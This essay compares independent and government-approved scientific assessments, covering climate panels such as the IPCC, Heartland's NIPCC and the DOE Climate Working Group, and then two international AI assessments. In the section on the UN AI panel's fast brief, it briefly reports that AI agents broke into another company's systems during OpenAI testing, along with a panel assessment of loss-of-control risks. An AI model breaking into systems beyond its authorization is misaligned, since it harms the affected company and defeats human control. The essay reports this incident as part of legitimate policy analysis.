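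Independent panels are faster, but by less than the two fastest examples suggest. The annual update is a 45-page paper that applies existing methods, whereas the IPCC must assess the methods too. The Academies' fast study addressed one question on which scientists already agreed. Longer reports on a single topic make a fairer comparison. The IPCC took almost three years over its report on 1.5°C, from the request at the Paris conference to approval. The Academies' study of how climate change affects individual weather events took 20 months from the committee's first meeting, not counting the time needed to set up the committee. An independent panel might therefore save about a year, which could still be enough to publish a report before a treaty conference.

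The claim that independent panels can publish findings unwelcome to governments has good support. Governments would probably never have approved the IPIE's sentence accusing them of deliberately misleading the public. A panel on disinformation would be nearly useless if it had to leave out the role of governments.

A panel that can state unwelcome findings can also start advocating policies. Elbeyi and colleagues wrote that policymakers "must enact" the urgent measures in their report, including laws on carbon reporting and lawsuits to enforce them. The IPCC's rules wouldn't allow that, but a panel can also set such limits for itself. The National Academies decline projects that would require value judgments and ask reviewers to look out for advocacy.

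### Who pays can still apply pressure

A more serious weakness is dependence on government funding. On 19 July 2026, three days after the Academies published their report on extreme weather, President Trump told officials to consider cutting off their federal funding. His stated complaint was about a different text, a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for federal judges (Zhang 2026, *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*).

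Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general had criticised that chapter in January. The Federal Judicial Center, which produces the manual with the Academies, removed the chapter from its online edition. Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to remove it from the Academies' website. The Academies have promised not to remove or revise past reports that have passed review. But after Trump's threat they made concessions on the chapter and agreed to review the process, according to Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026). Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026) reports that the argument over their funding continued in late September.

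Outside pressure may also have affected who wrote the report on extreme weather. In January 2025 the Academies removed a committee member on the same day that an oil industry blog criticised her for saying that this kind of science had a role in litigation. She worked on climate lawsuits for an advocacy group, so there was a reasonable case for removing her, but the timing makes it look like a response to the blog. Another member resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the Trump administration would target the panel.

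*Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the Academies had already lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of their current studies, said the leaders had tried to keep a low profile and that this "did nothing to limit the attacks". None of this involved an official editing a finding. But an organisation trying not to annoy its main funder may choose safer subjects, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

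The usual answer to dependence on one funder is to have many. The International Panel on Social Progress seeks money from universities, foundations, international organisations and individual donors so that none can interfere. This won't stop accusations of bias. House Republicans complained that the sponsors of the extreme weather study included the Bezos Earth Fund and the Heising-Simons Foundation, and one committee chairman objected to using private donors' money for the fast study. But having many funders can stop any one of them from closing the panel. The IPCC has been safer than the Academies in this respect because when it lost its largest donor, other governments could make up some of the difference.

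Governments can also shut down the assessments they run. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted the US National Climate Assessment, which Congress requires, and dismissed hundreds of people working on it. Some of them continued without the government and published the first paper of a new series in two scientific journals in 2026, according to UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*. The series doesn't replace the official assessment, last published in 2023, but it gives American mayors planning flood defences a more recent source.

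### Who takes part, and who has to respond

Independent panels often draw their authors from a few rich countries. The institutions behind the 2026 climate indicators are in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia, with none in Africa or Latin America. Bolin warned that countries distrust assessments in which their own people played no part, and his warning applies to independent panels as much as it did to the early IPCC.

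A panel can choose to recruit experts from more countries without having governments as members. The American Meteorological Society's yearly review of the climate used contributions from 625 scientists in 60 countries, according to Climate.us' *Highlights from 'State of the Climate in 2025'* (2026). The IPIE's climate report had 14 authors, including people from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and South Africa. They still found that research on their subject came overwhelmingly from richer countries, an imbalance that a diverse team can't fully make up for. A Kenyan scientist on a panel also doesn't speak for Kenya's government, which may care more about being consulted itself.

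No one is required to respond to most independent panels, so the IPIE can publish an excellent report and hear nothing from any ministry. Governments can accept a duty to respond without gaining any control over the text, as the parties to the ozone treaty did. In the United States, the Clean Air Act similarly requires the EPA to consider the Academies' advice, but the EPA's later decision to rescind the endangerment finding shows that it doesn't have to follow that advice. A requirement to publish a written reply within a few months would be a little stronger, because officials would have to say which findings they rejected and why, but it would have no more power than line-by-line approval to make a government act.

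### Borrowed methods and public data

The annual indicators can't show that independent scientists would manage without the IPCC. Forster and colleagues say they don't consider fundamentally different approaches to those in the sixth assessment or try to match its breadth. Hundreds of IPCC authors had already argued about how to separate human from natural warming, so the team could start from the result. Readers can also trust the updates more easily because the figures continue a series that governments have accepted.

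The methods, however, came from the scientists who wrote and reviewed the long chapters. The indicators therefore depended heavily on the IPCC bringing experts together, and much less on line-by-line approval. A large independent panel with the same authors could probably have produced the same methods, but it would have had more trouble getting nearly every country to treat them as the standard.

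The team depends on governments in a more basic way, because public agencies run most of the satellites, ocean instruments and archives that supply its data. In February 2026 experts from the Global Climate Observing System, which coordinates climate measurements internationally, judged that many parts of the network were under considerable threat. These included measurements of the heat entering and leaving the Earth and of the heat stored in the ocean, which the team needs to calculate how fast the planet is gaining heat. The World Climate Research Programme has lost about half its funding. Excluding governments from approving the text doesn't protect the data, because a government that dislikes an indicator can still stop paying for the measurements behind it.

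## One authoritative report or several competing ones

If scientists can assess climate change without a plenary of governments, several groups can do it at once, and their reports may disagree. Some critics of the IPCC would welcome that, because they think a sole official panel becomes slow and complacent, as a company without competitors does. Defenders of a single report reply that each government would pick whichever report suited it.

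### A monopoly on advice

The economist Richard Tol made the critics' case in *Regulating Knowledge Monopolies* (2011), arguing that anyone can publish a book about climate change, but governments at treaty talks rely on one supplier of scientific advice. Jessica Weinkle later restated the argument, explaining that alternatives to the IPCC exist but its dominance makes it hard for them to compete.

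Weinkle, following Tol, describes the IPCC as a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can do the job more cheaply than two. Water companies are the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would be a waste. Assessments are similar because reading the literature takes the same amount of work however many governments use the result, and the few hundred people who know a subject best can't write three reports at once.

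Economists expect a seller without competitors to charge too much, let quality slip and see little reason to innovate. The IPCC gives its reports away, so the equivalent of overcharging would be demanding too much unpaid time from its authors. Facts that fit these expectations are easy to find. The sixth assessment took more than six years, its authors had to answer almost 200,000 comments, and the IPCC still divides its work among three groups, as it did in 1990.

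But these facts have other explanations. The IPCC is slow largely because the governments it serves have to agree on everything. It also changed how it presented sea-level rise after scientists criticised its 2007 report, although no rival was about to replace it. Its authors care about their reputations among other scientists, an incentive a water company doesn't have.

The usual remedies for a monopoly are to let in competitors or to regulate it. Regulation makes more sense for a natural monopoly, since breaking one up loses the savings from having a single producer. Tol's title, "Regulating Knowledge Monopolies", refers to this remedy. For the IPCC, a regulator would be an outside body that could check how it chooses authors and handles criticism. The InterAcademy Council did this once, in 2010, but nobody does it regularly.

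Tol was a senior author of the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts, but withdrew from the team writing the summary because he found the draft too alarmist. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011), in *IPCC as a knowledge monopoly*, called his paper one of the most interesting analyses of the IPCC's problems.

### Five proposals from 2010

In February 2010, soon after the Himalayan glacier error became widely known, the journal *Nature* asked five scientists who had worked on IPCC reports what to do with the organisation. The table draws on the long extracts in Climate Audit's *What to do with the IPCC?* (2010).

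| Scientist | Proposal | Authors | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Stocker, University of Bern | Keep the IPCC and apply its rules strictly | Volunteers, as now | As now |
| Jeff Price, WWF | Keep it, but publish more and faster | The most expert nominees, regardless of balance | Yearly reviews of the literature |
| Mike Hulme, University of East Anglia | Dissolve it after the fifth assessment and create a global science panel, regional panels and a policy panel | Separate experts for each; 50 to 100 for policy | Short reports on a rolling basis; policy studies in 6 to 12 months |
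| Eduardo Zorita, GKSS Research Centre | Replace it with an international climate agency | 200 full-time scientists chosen by scientific unions | Every two years |
| John Christy, University of Alabama in Huntsville | Replace the printed volumes with a "Wikipedia-IPCC" | Small groups chosen by learned societies for three-year terms | Continuous |

Zorita wanted the agency to be independent of government, industry and academia. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff inspect nuclear sites and report what they find. He also pointed to the European Central Bank, the International Energy Agency and the US Congressional Budget Office, which in his view produce respected reports under strong political pressure.

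The comparison is useful because the IAEA's member states don't negotiate the wording of its inspection reports. But governments founded the IAEA, pay for it and sit on its board. They tolerate unwelcome reports partly because each wants to know what the others are doing with uranium. A climate agency would be in a weaker position, since its most unwelcome findings would be about what its own funders ought to worry about. A permanent staff would at least avoid exhausting volunteers, although 200 people with one employer might come to think alike.

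Christy objected instead that many governments had come to nominate only authors who agreed with their stated policy, which he wrote had produced "a disturbing homogeneity of thought". He proposed a living document whose lead authors would manage sections and make room for competing views.

None of the five suggested setting up a second body to assess the same questions. Zorita's agency would have been a stronger monopoly than the IPCC, because it would also have checked and stored climate data and coordinated the computer simulations. Hulme would have divided the work by subject and region, so his panels would have had little to compete over.

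### Choosing the convenient report

Competition might help one reader and mislead another. Suppose the sea will rise by 60 centimetres, and five honest panels estimate the rise. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Someone who averages the five estimates will typically be off by about 4.5 centimetres (10 divided by the square root of 5), compared with about 10 centimetres for someone who relies on one panel.

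Suppose a government doesn't want to pay for sea walls and quotes the lowest of the five estimates. On average, that will be about 48 centimetres, which is 12 centimetres too low even though every panel was honest. With a single panel, the government couldn't have chosen among estimates, and the error would have been as likely to be too high as too low.

Those who profit from doubt can make this worse by paying for a sixth report. If it gives a figure of 20 centimetres, the average of all six falls only to about 53, but the government that wants a low number can now quote 20. The sixth report can serve this purpose without persuading many scientists, as long as it looks respectable enough to cite. Tobacco companies used this approach for decades, paying for research that kept the dangers of smoking looking unsettled.

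Governments learned something similar from the two conflicting American assessments of 1983. But governments have also ignored an official report when it was the only one. The Dutch Delta Commission estimated a higher sea-level rise than the IPCC did, which shows that a rival assessment can be useful to a country that wants to know the worst case. So the effect of competition depends a lot on who reads the reports and what they want from them.

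### The Heartland Institute's panel

The clearest attempt to compete with the IPCC is the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), which the physicist Fred Singer started in the 2000s as a "Team B" to give a second opinion. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois, published the panel's first report, *Nature, Not Human Activity, Rules the Climate*, in 2008. From 2009 it published much longer volumes called *Climate Change Reconsidered*. It released one of about a thousand pages in September 2013, ten days before the IPCC published its summary of the physical science.

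Its organisers make a case similar to Tol's. They argue that governments created the IPCC to look for human influence on the climate, and that governments gain power when it finds some, so a panel with no government sponsor can examine the evidence more freely. Singer led the work with Craig Idso, who runs a centre that promotes the benefits of carbon dioxide, and the Australian geologist Robert Carter. Several dozen others contributed to the work or reviewed it.

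The report reviewed published studies, as the IPCC does, but concentrated on those its authors thought the IPCC had neglected. This approach could produce a useful list of overlooked papers, but it can't show what the evidence as a whole supports, because the papers were chosen partly for disagreeing with the IPCC.

Heartland budget documents that leaked in 2012 put the cost of the reports at about $300,000 a year, including $11,600 a month for Idso. (The scientist who obtained them had posed as a Heartland board member, and Heartland said that a strategy memo released with them was a forgery.) Heartland has said that family foundations, not companies, paid for the reports, but ExxonMobil had given money to Heartland itself until 2006. Even if no donor tried to influence the findings, the publisher had a settled position on climate policy and was paying the lead authors.

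In 2013 a library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences translated some of the material into Chinese. Heartland presented this as an endorsement, but withdrew the claim after the academy called it completely false. In 2017 Heartland began mailing a short book by the panel's leaders to American science teachers, hoping to reach about 200,000 of them. The panel had no visible influence on the climate treaty.

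This is poor evidence that the IPCC's monopoly keeps out good competitors. Nobody stopped Heartland from publishing. Scientists could read the result, and most of them thought it was wrong.

### Five authors chosen by a minister

A stronger rival, backed by a government department, appeared in 2025. That spring Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, assembled a five-member Climate Working Group. It included Curry, formerly of Georgia Tech, and Christy, who had proposed the Wikipedia-style IPCC. E&E News' *DOE reframes climate consensus as a debate* identifies the others as Roy Spencer, Christy's colleague at Alabama; Steve Koonin, a former Energy Department official and top scientist at BP; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist.

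The Department of Energy received a final draft of the report by 28 May, CBS News reported, and published it on 29 July. The department's *Climate* page lists the main conclusions, including that warming appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The EPA cited the report that summer when it proposed to rescind its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

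Wright wrote in the foreword that he had chosen the authors for their rigour and honesty and had "exerted no control over their conclusions". Curry (2025), who quotes the foreword, joined because she saw a chance to set the record straight. She says each author approved the text line by line, but that they weren't seeking consensus. They picked topics they thought mattered for American policy, partly based on their own expertise.

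All this may be true, but a promise of editorial freedom can mean little when a minister picks the members. Wright decided who would be in the group, and a minister who knows what five people have argued for years doesn't need to edit them. The group was still an independent panel on the usual definition, because no government approved the wording.

Eight scientists and administrators inside the Energy Department reviewed the draft. Curry found several of the reviews very useful and said they led to "fairly minor changes". RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026), written by climate scientists after a court released the replies to the reviewers, argues that almost none of those replies dealt with the substance.

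The Department of Energy (2025) called its climate report a draft and gave the public 30 days to comment. Curry expected the department to arrange an outside peer review as well. It hadn't done so by early September, when the comment period closed, according to The Guardian's *Trump team’s contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025).

More than 85 climate experts organised their own review that month, which ran to more than 400 pages. *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025), which summarised the result, says the working group's five authors cited selectively and left out statistical tests. For example, the group saw "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise but did no statistical analysis. Dessler and Kopp point out that the global rate had more than doubled in about 30 years, from 0.08 to 0.18 inches a year (2 to 4.6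 millimetres). The group also tested climate models against the American Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet and where changes in land use have offset much of the warming.

Nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its own authors' work, and in two chapters the share was over a quarter. The average in the IPCC's latest physical science report was 2.4%. Citing yourself isn't a mistake, and five people will do more of it than a team of hundreds, but it means the authors were often assessing their own research.

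*Wright defends Trump administration's climate change report* (Colman, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Wright said the report contained just one disputed fact. Critics had written 400 pages about the report, but most of their complaints were about what it left out. Curry wrote in Climate Etc.'s *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) that nearly all the comments Carbon Brief collected from scientists used the label "misleading", and that the factual errors were mostly wrong names or citations. A report can mislead without containing a false sentence, and governments' cuts to the IPCC's Berlin summary in 2014 raised the same problem.

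In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, McKitrick (2026) argues that the group was more open than the IPCC. IPCC reviewers aren't allowed to share drafts or comments until the final report is out, whereas the group knew that the public would see its draft and the comments before it replied to them. This is a fair point about the comment period, but in the months before it, the public didn't know that the report was being written or who was writing it. IPCC authors' names are public before they start writing.

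Roger Pielke wrote in *Science is Not Team Sport* that both sides had shown how not to assess science. He found the group's report "pretty strong" on emissions scenarios and extreme weather, his own subjects, and accused its critics of making false statements because they would not concede anything. He isn't neutral, since the group cited his research and, according to RealClimate, Energy Department officials briefed him on the project in June, before it was public.

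Some of his complaints have merit. Dessler and Kopp themselves put current emissions near the middle of the range of scenarios, which supports the group's warning against relying on the most extreme ones. But the IPCC had already described those scenarios as unlikely in 2021, so the group wasn't revealing anything the IPCC had hidden. He is less convincing when he mocks the critics for writing that changes may be occurring even where records show no statistically significant trend, because a short or noisy record may hide a real trend.

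The National Academies' fast study of the same evidence came out on 17 September 2025 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled the same day in a case that the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had brought against the Energy Department.

The case concerned the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires outside groups advising the government to have a fair balance of views, announce their meetings and open their records. The government argued that the five had only exchanged facts with officials. Young disagreed, finding that the report was "no mere 'review' of the literature" and gave policy advice, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt* (2025).

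Wright had already disbanded the group. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim that the Energy Department had broken the law, and that the judge ordered the Energy Department to hand over the records. In the final judgment, on 30 January 2026, he declared that the law had applied to the group. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025), he dismissed the case against the EPA because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. This gives some support to McKitrick's statement that the authors never met the EPA's team. The judge didn't decide whether the science was right, and the report stayed in the public record.

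In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding on legal grounds. McKitrick says the agency neither accepted nor rejected the group's work, because it had concluded that it had no authority to make findings about climate science. But in the final rule, as quoted in RealClimate's *EPA's final ruling on CO2* (2026), the EPA also mentions concerns that commenters had raised about the report, and says it did not rely on the report "for any aspect" of its decision. The critics seem to have made the report harder to use, though they didn't save the finding.

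### What to check in a panel that calls itself independent

Neither Heartland's panel nor Wright's group needed government approval for what it wrote, so freedom from that approval can't be enough to make an assessment reliable. The two cases suggest five better criteria for judging one.

A reader can first check who chose the panel's members, whether others could nominate people, and whether the names were public before the writing began. It also helps to look up what the members had already published. If that is enough to predict the report's conclusions, the report adds little. A balanced panel needs members who would object if the others went too far, though it doesn't need one for every opinion.

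Members should also declare their interests, including who pays them and what they have argued in public. The Energy Department published short biographies of its five authors, which helps a little. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) discloses in an appendix the conflicts of interest that the Academies considered unavoidable. Readers of a Heartland volume learned only from a leak what its lead author earned.

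Outside review is most useful when the panel publishes its replies to the reviewers. Eight employees of the department that commissioned one report reviewed it, so the review was not independent of the department, however good the reviewers were. The government withheld their names until a judge ordered it to release them in January 2026, and their comments became public only because of a lawsuit. The Academies also keep reviewers' comments secret, but outsiders check the committee's replies.

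How a panel treats contrary evidence is probably the best of these tests, and the hardest for an outsider to apply. An outsider can find the strongest study on the other side and check whether the panel explains why it disagrees. The Climate Working Group's passage on sea level fails this test, since Dessler and Kopp found that it doesn't discuss the many papers that report an acceleration. Heartland's panel set out to collect evidence on one side, so it was very unlikely to pass.

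Finally, a panel should be able to correct its mistakes. Curry thought several of the comments were useful and worth considering in a revision, but no revised report has appeared. McKitrick blames court-imposed conditions that stop the five from answering comments as a group or publishing a new version. The rulings listed in the Climate Litigation Database are mostly about releasing records, and Wright disbanded the group before the first of them. Still, five people who can't legally meet as a committee can't easily issue a joint reply. The IPCC was slow to respond to its glacier error, but it still existed to do so. Whoever is to blame in this case, the draft is still online and no one is responsible for fixing it.

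The critics' review of the Energy Department report doesn't do very well by these standards either. Its authors recruited themselves, some stayed anonymous, and each team was responsible only for its own section. They had a month to write it and acknowledged that they had surely made errors. Their work is better read as a very long peer review than as a competing assessment. It was useful because it quoted specific claims and gave evidence against them that readers could check.

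These signs are more useful for spotting a bad panel than for confirming a good one. A determined sponsor can imitate most of them. Heartland copied the IPCC's name, chapters and summary for policymakers, and could have copied a disclosure form too. Real safeguards also miss errors. The IPCC published its review comments and still printed the wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers.

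### When a second opinion is worth having

Wright's group was the government's replacement for the US National Climate Assessment, not a competitor to it or the IPCC. He assembled the group shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next national assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The real competition came from the Academies, which paid for their study themselves.

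Competition works better when the competitors have to explain their differences. In the 1990s, for example, the satellite record produced by Christy and Spencer, two of Wright's five authors, showed the lower atmosphere barely warming, and many people cited it against the climate models. Remote Sensing Systems, a company, analysed data from the same satellites and got a warmer result. Its scientists found in 1998 that the satellites' slowly falling orbits had biased the record. In 2005 they found a mistake in how Christy and Spencer had corrected for the time of day at which the satellites passed overhead. Christy and Spencer accepted the finding and revised their record upwards.

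Using the same raw data helped here, because any difference between the two teams' results had to come from the analysis. But a fault in the instruments would have misled both teams equally, so comparing their results could not have revealed it. In the sea-level example, if half of each panel's error (measured as variance) comes from a source they all share, the average of five panels will typically be off by almost 8 centimetres instead of 4.5. Adding more panels won't reduce that error below 7 centimetres.

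Rival climate assessments often draw on the same earlier reports or the same people, as well as the same data. The Academies' committee relied heavily on earlier IPCC and national assessments, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than if it had reviewed the literature afresh. On the other side, the same few people keep appearing. Christy wrote one of the 2010 proposals, Curry promoted Tol's monopoly argument in 2011, and both were writing for Wright in 2025. Shared funders are a problem too, even if they don't interfere, because a foundation or ministry that pays for several panels may choose the same sort of people for all of them.

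Pielke suggests that a government with competing views on climate science could bring the experts together and ask them to record where they agree and disagree. That would keep much of the benefit of competing assessments without making ministers choose between several reports. It would also take fewer resources than running several full assessments, which matters most to small countries, whose one or two climate officials already struggle to read the existing report. But it requires a sponsor who wants to know the answer, and Pielke saw no sign that the Trump administration did.

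## Two assessments of AI set up by governments and written by experts

Governments asked for both international assessments of artificial intelligence but left the wording to experts. The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications with a chair and a secretariat but no member states. The UN AI Panel is a standing body of 40 people appointed by the General Assembly. No government can block a sentence in either assessment, so they are a useful test of what happens when governments start an assessment but give up control of its text.

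### The report that began at Bletchley

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific account of the most advanced AI systems. Yoshua Bengio became chair of the resulting report, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, and it has about 150 pages, not counting references.

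The British government pays for the work and owns the copyright. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does its own research on AI risks. The other five come from Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

Governments comment through an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its members, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, which often argue over sentences at the IPCC. Outside specialists check early drafts, and then the panel gives technical feedback on a full draft. Senior researchers, civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, comment on the same draft. The writers therefore get the comments that make government review useful at the IPCC, but they have full discretion over what to change, and no government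 has a veto.

But the process is less open than the IPCC's. IPCC authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the answers. Bengio and colleagues promise only that the writers will consider feedback and use it "where appropriate". Without published replies, outsiders can't see what OpenAI or China asked for, or why the writers agreed or refused.

The more than 100 experts the report claims to have drawn on include advisers as well as writers. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. Bengio takes ultimate responsibility for it. The report therefore shows what a team of about 30 thought worth saying after hearing from many others, which is weaker than agreement among 100 people.

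The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, and it isn't in the report's list of countries that nominated advisers. At the IPCC, a government that unhappy could have held up the summary for days. The AI report still came out in time for the AI summit in New Delhi, and India's technology minister wrote a foreword to it. India defends its powers at the IPCC vigorously, so its support for a text it couldn't edit is some evidence against the ownership argument, but not strong evidence, because no treaty on AI depends on the report and India gives up nothing by supporting it.

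### A panel that 117 governments voted for

World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI. Their diplomats then negotiated its terms, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025 as resolution 79/325.

Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reports that the UN announced the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts on 4 February 2026. The Assembly approved it eight days later by 117 votes to 2. Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* names the two opponents as the United States and Paraguay. Because the Assembly decided by vote, they couldn't block the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

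Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote, because members serve in a personal capacity. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, and eight are African. The United Nations counts 19 women and 21 men. Nationality doesn't show where someone works, but this is a much wider range of people than most independent panels recruit.

Governments have limited the panel mainly by restricting what it can study. It may not cover military matters, and its members take this to also exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. That boundary will be hard to maintain, since an AI system that could help a terrorist make a pathogen could presumably help an army too.

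Governments can also close the panel. The Assembly may decide whether to continue it at the session that begins in September 2027, well before the first members finish their three-year terms. A government that dislikes a finding can't change it but can argue at that session for narrowing the panel's mandate or ending it altogether.

The resolution moves the political bargaining to a separate meeting. The panel presents its yearly report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and others that was first held in Geneva in July 2026. The second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed one, will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which delegates can negotiate without changing the experts' report.

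### What developing countries asked for

The developing countries had wanted a closer connection between governments and the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they argued governments should give the panel some administrative and governance guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which a government might influence the panel. This is one side's account, but it fits what governments said in public when the Assembly appointed the members. The European Union and Britain stressed independence, China wanted the panel to put capacity-building first, and Iran said that developing countries must be heard.

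The countries with the least power over AI wanted more government involvement, probably because a country with few AI researchers and no big AI company has hardly any way to influence such a panel except through its government. Rich countries lose less by keeping governments out, because their universities and companies already employ many of the likely candidates. Bert Bolin saw much the same problem in the early IPCC.

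Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, acknowledged this when she and Bengio briefed the Assembly in June 2026. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she said independence was contentious because developing countries know what it means to depend on systems they didn't build and can't inspect. Those countries didn't get the link they wanted, but they did get regional balance among the members, appointment by an assembly in which every country has a vote, and a guarantee that one co-chair comes from a developing country.

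Governments found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. They also wanted to protect it from the UN, whose agencies compete with one another for money and for mandates on AI. Oweke reports that governments didn't want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, though other agencies supply some of the staff.

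At the June briefing, governments could question the co-chairs about their work for the first time. The developing countries' bloc asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations. Bengio replied that the panel doesn't make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. The European Union suggested nine subjects for short briefs. India wanted as much attention to AI's benefits as to its risks. Its delegate also said that keeping to the agreed mandate was essential for "broad ownership" of the panel's work, although India would have no chance to approve the findings.

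### Rules the panel had to write for itself

The General Assembly's resolution is four pages long and contains no procedure for reviewing drafts, settling disagreements or removing a member with a conflict of interest from a discussion. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides such rules. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague text so that it would pass.

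The members therefore had to invent a procedure while writing their first report. They first met on 3 March 2026 and published the report on 1 July, after three days together in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. Bengio told the Assembly that they had formed seven working groups, and that every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions.

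In Madrid they also discussed what to do if one member strongly rejected a conclusion. They decided that everyone would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would state any refusal at the end. No member could veto the majority's conclusions. Nobody refused, which may mean that the members agreed. But members of the American medical panels also rarely used their right to dissent, and these 40 people may have been reluctant to refuse after working together for four months under a tight deadline.

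In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Ressa was more candid in June, when she said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, the report probably understates what some members believe, though no government made them tone it down.

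The lack of outside review is a more serious weakness. The preliminary report describes the members' own meetings but no outside reviewers, and Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might later set up a way to consult other experts. Forty people from many fields will catch many of each other's mistakes, but they can't include a specialist in everything the report covers, from African languages to the labour market. The IPCC's glacier error got through because no glacier specialist was checking the chapter. The Safety Report is better protected against such errors because outside specialists see its early drafts.

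### A brief in about two months

The panel works fast by the standards of international assessments. Common Dreams reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them. On 21 September, the day before world leaders began their annual debate in New York, the panel published a short assessment of what the incident implied for human control of AI. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

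The panel had not planned this brief. The possible subjects it listed on 1 July included the environment, child safety and the governance of AI, but not a security incident. At the IPCC, governments would have had to agree on an outline first, which can take months.

Working quickly had drawbacks. The panel released an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. But the US National Academies got outside reviews even for their seven-week study of greenhouse gases. A fast brief can have outside reviewers if the panel recruits them in advance.

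A way to publish between yearly reports is close to essential in this field. The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year. The Safety Report, which has the same problem, published two short updates between its editions, on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards that November.

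### Priorities, disagreement and company evidence

The most detailed criticism of the panel came a week after its report, from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has asked readers to trust its independence without showing how it secures that independence. They don't oppose the project, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

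Tucker and colleagues first object to the report's priorities. They think it emphasizes the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks over the everyday harms of existing AI, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. This is somewhat unfair to the report, because most of its eight headline findings are about who controls AI, who lacks access to it, and how it affects human rights and public information. However, the panel's first brief was about losing control of AI, the subject with which Bengio is most closely associated. Tucker and colleagues are also right that the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

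The complaint about hidden disagreement is stronger. The panel describes its job as documenting where scientists agree and disagree. The report lists seven areas in which the evidence doesn't yet support confident conclusions, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. That list is useful, but a minister would learn from it only that the answers aren't known. A minister would learn more from reading that some members expect large job losses and others don't, with the reasons on each side. Tucker and colleagues recommend presenting competing views in this way and using a standard vocabulary for confidence, as the IPCC does.

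They also call the report inconsistent, because it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. The reference list partly supports this, since it includes documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of this is unavoidable, because only a company can set out its own safety policy. But one of the critics' examples, the estimate of how fast task lengths are doubling, comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models but doesn't sell them. The panel could answer most of the objection by marking which claims depend on a company's own account, much as IPCC authors are supposed to flag unreviewed sources.

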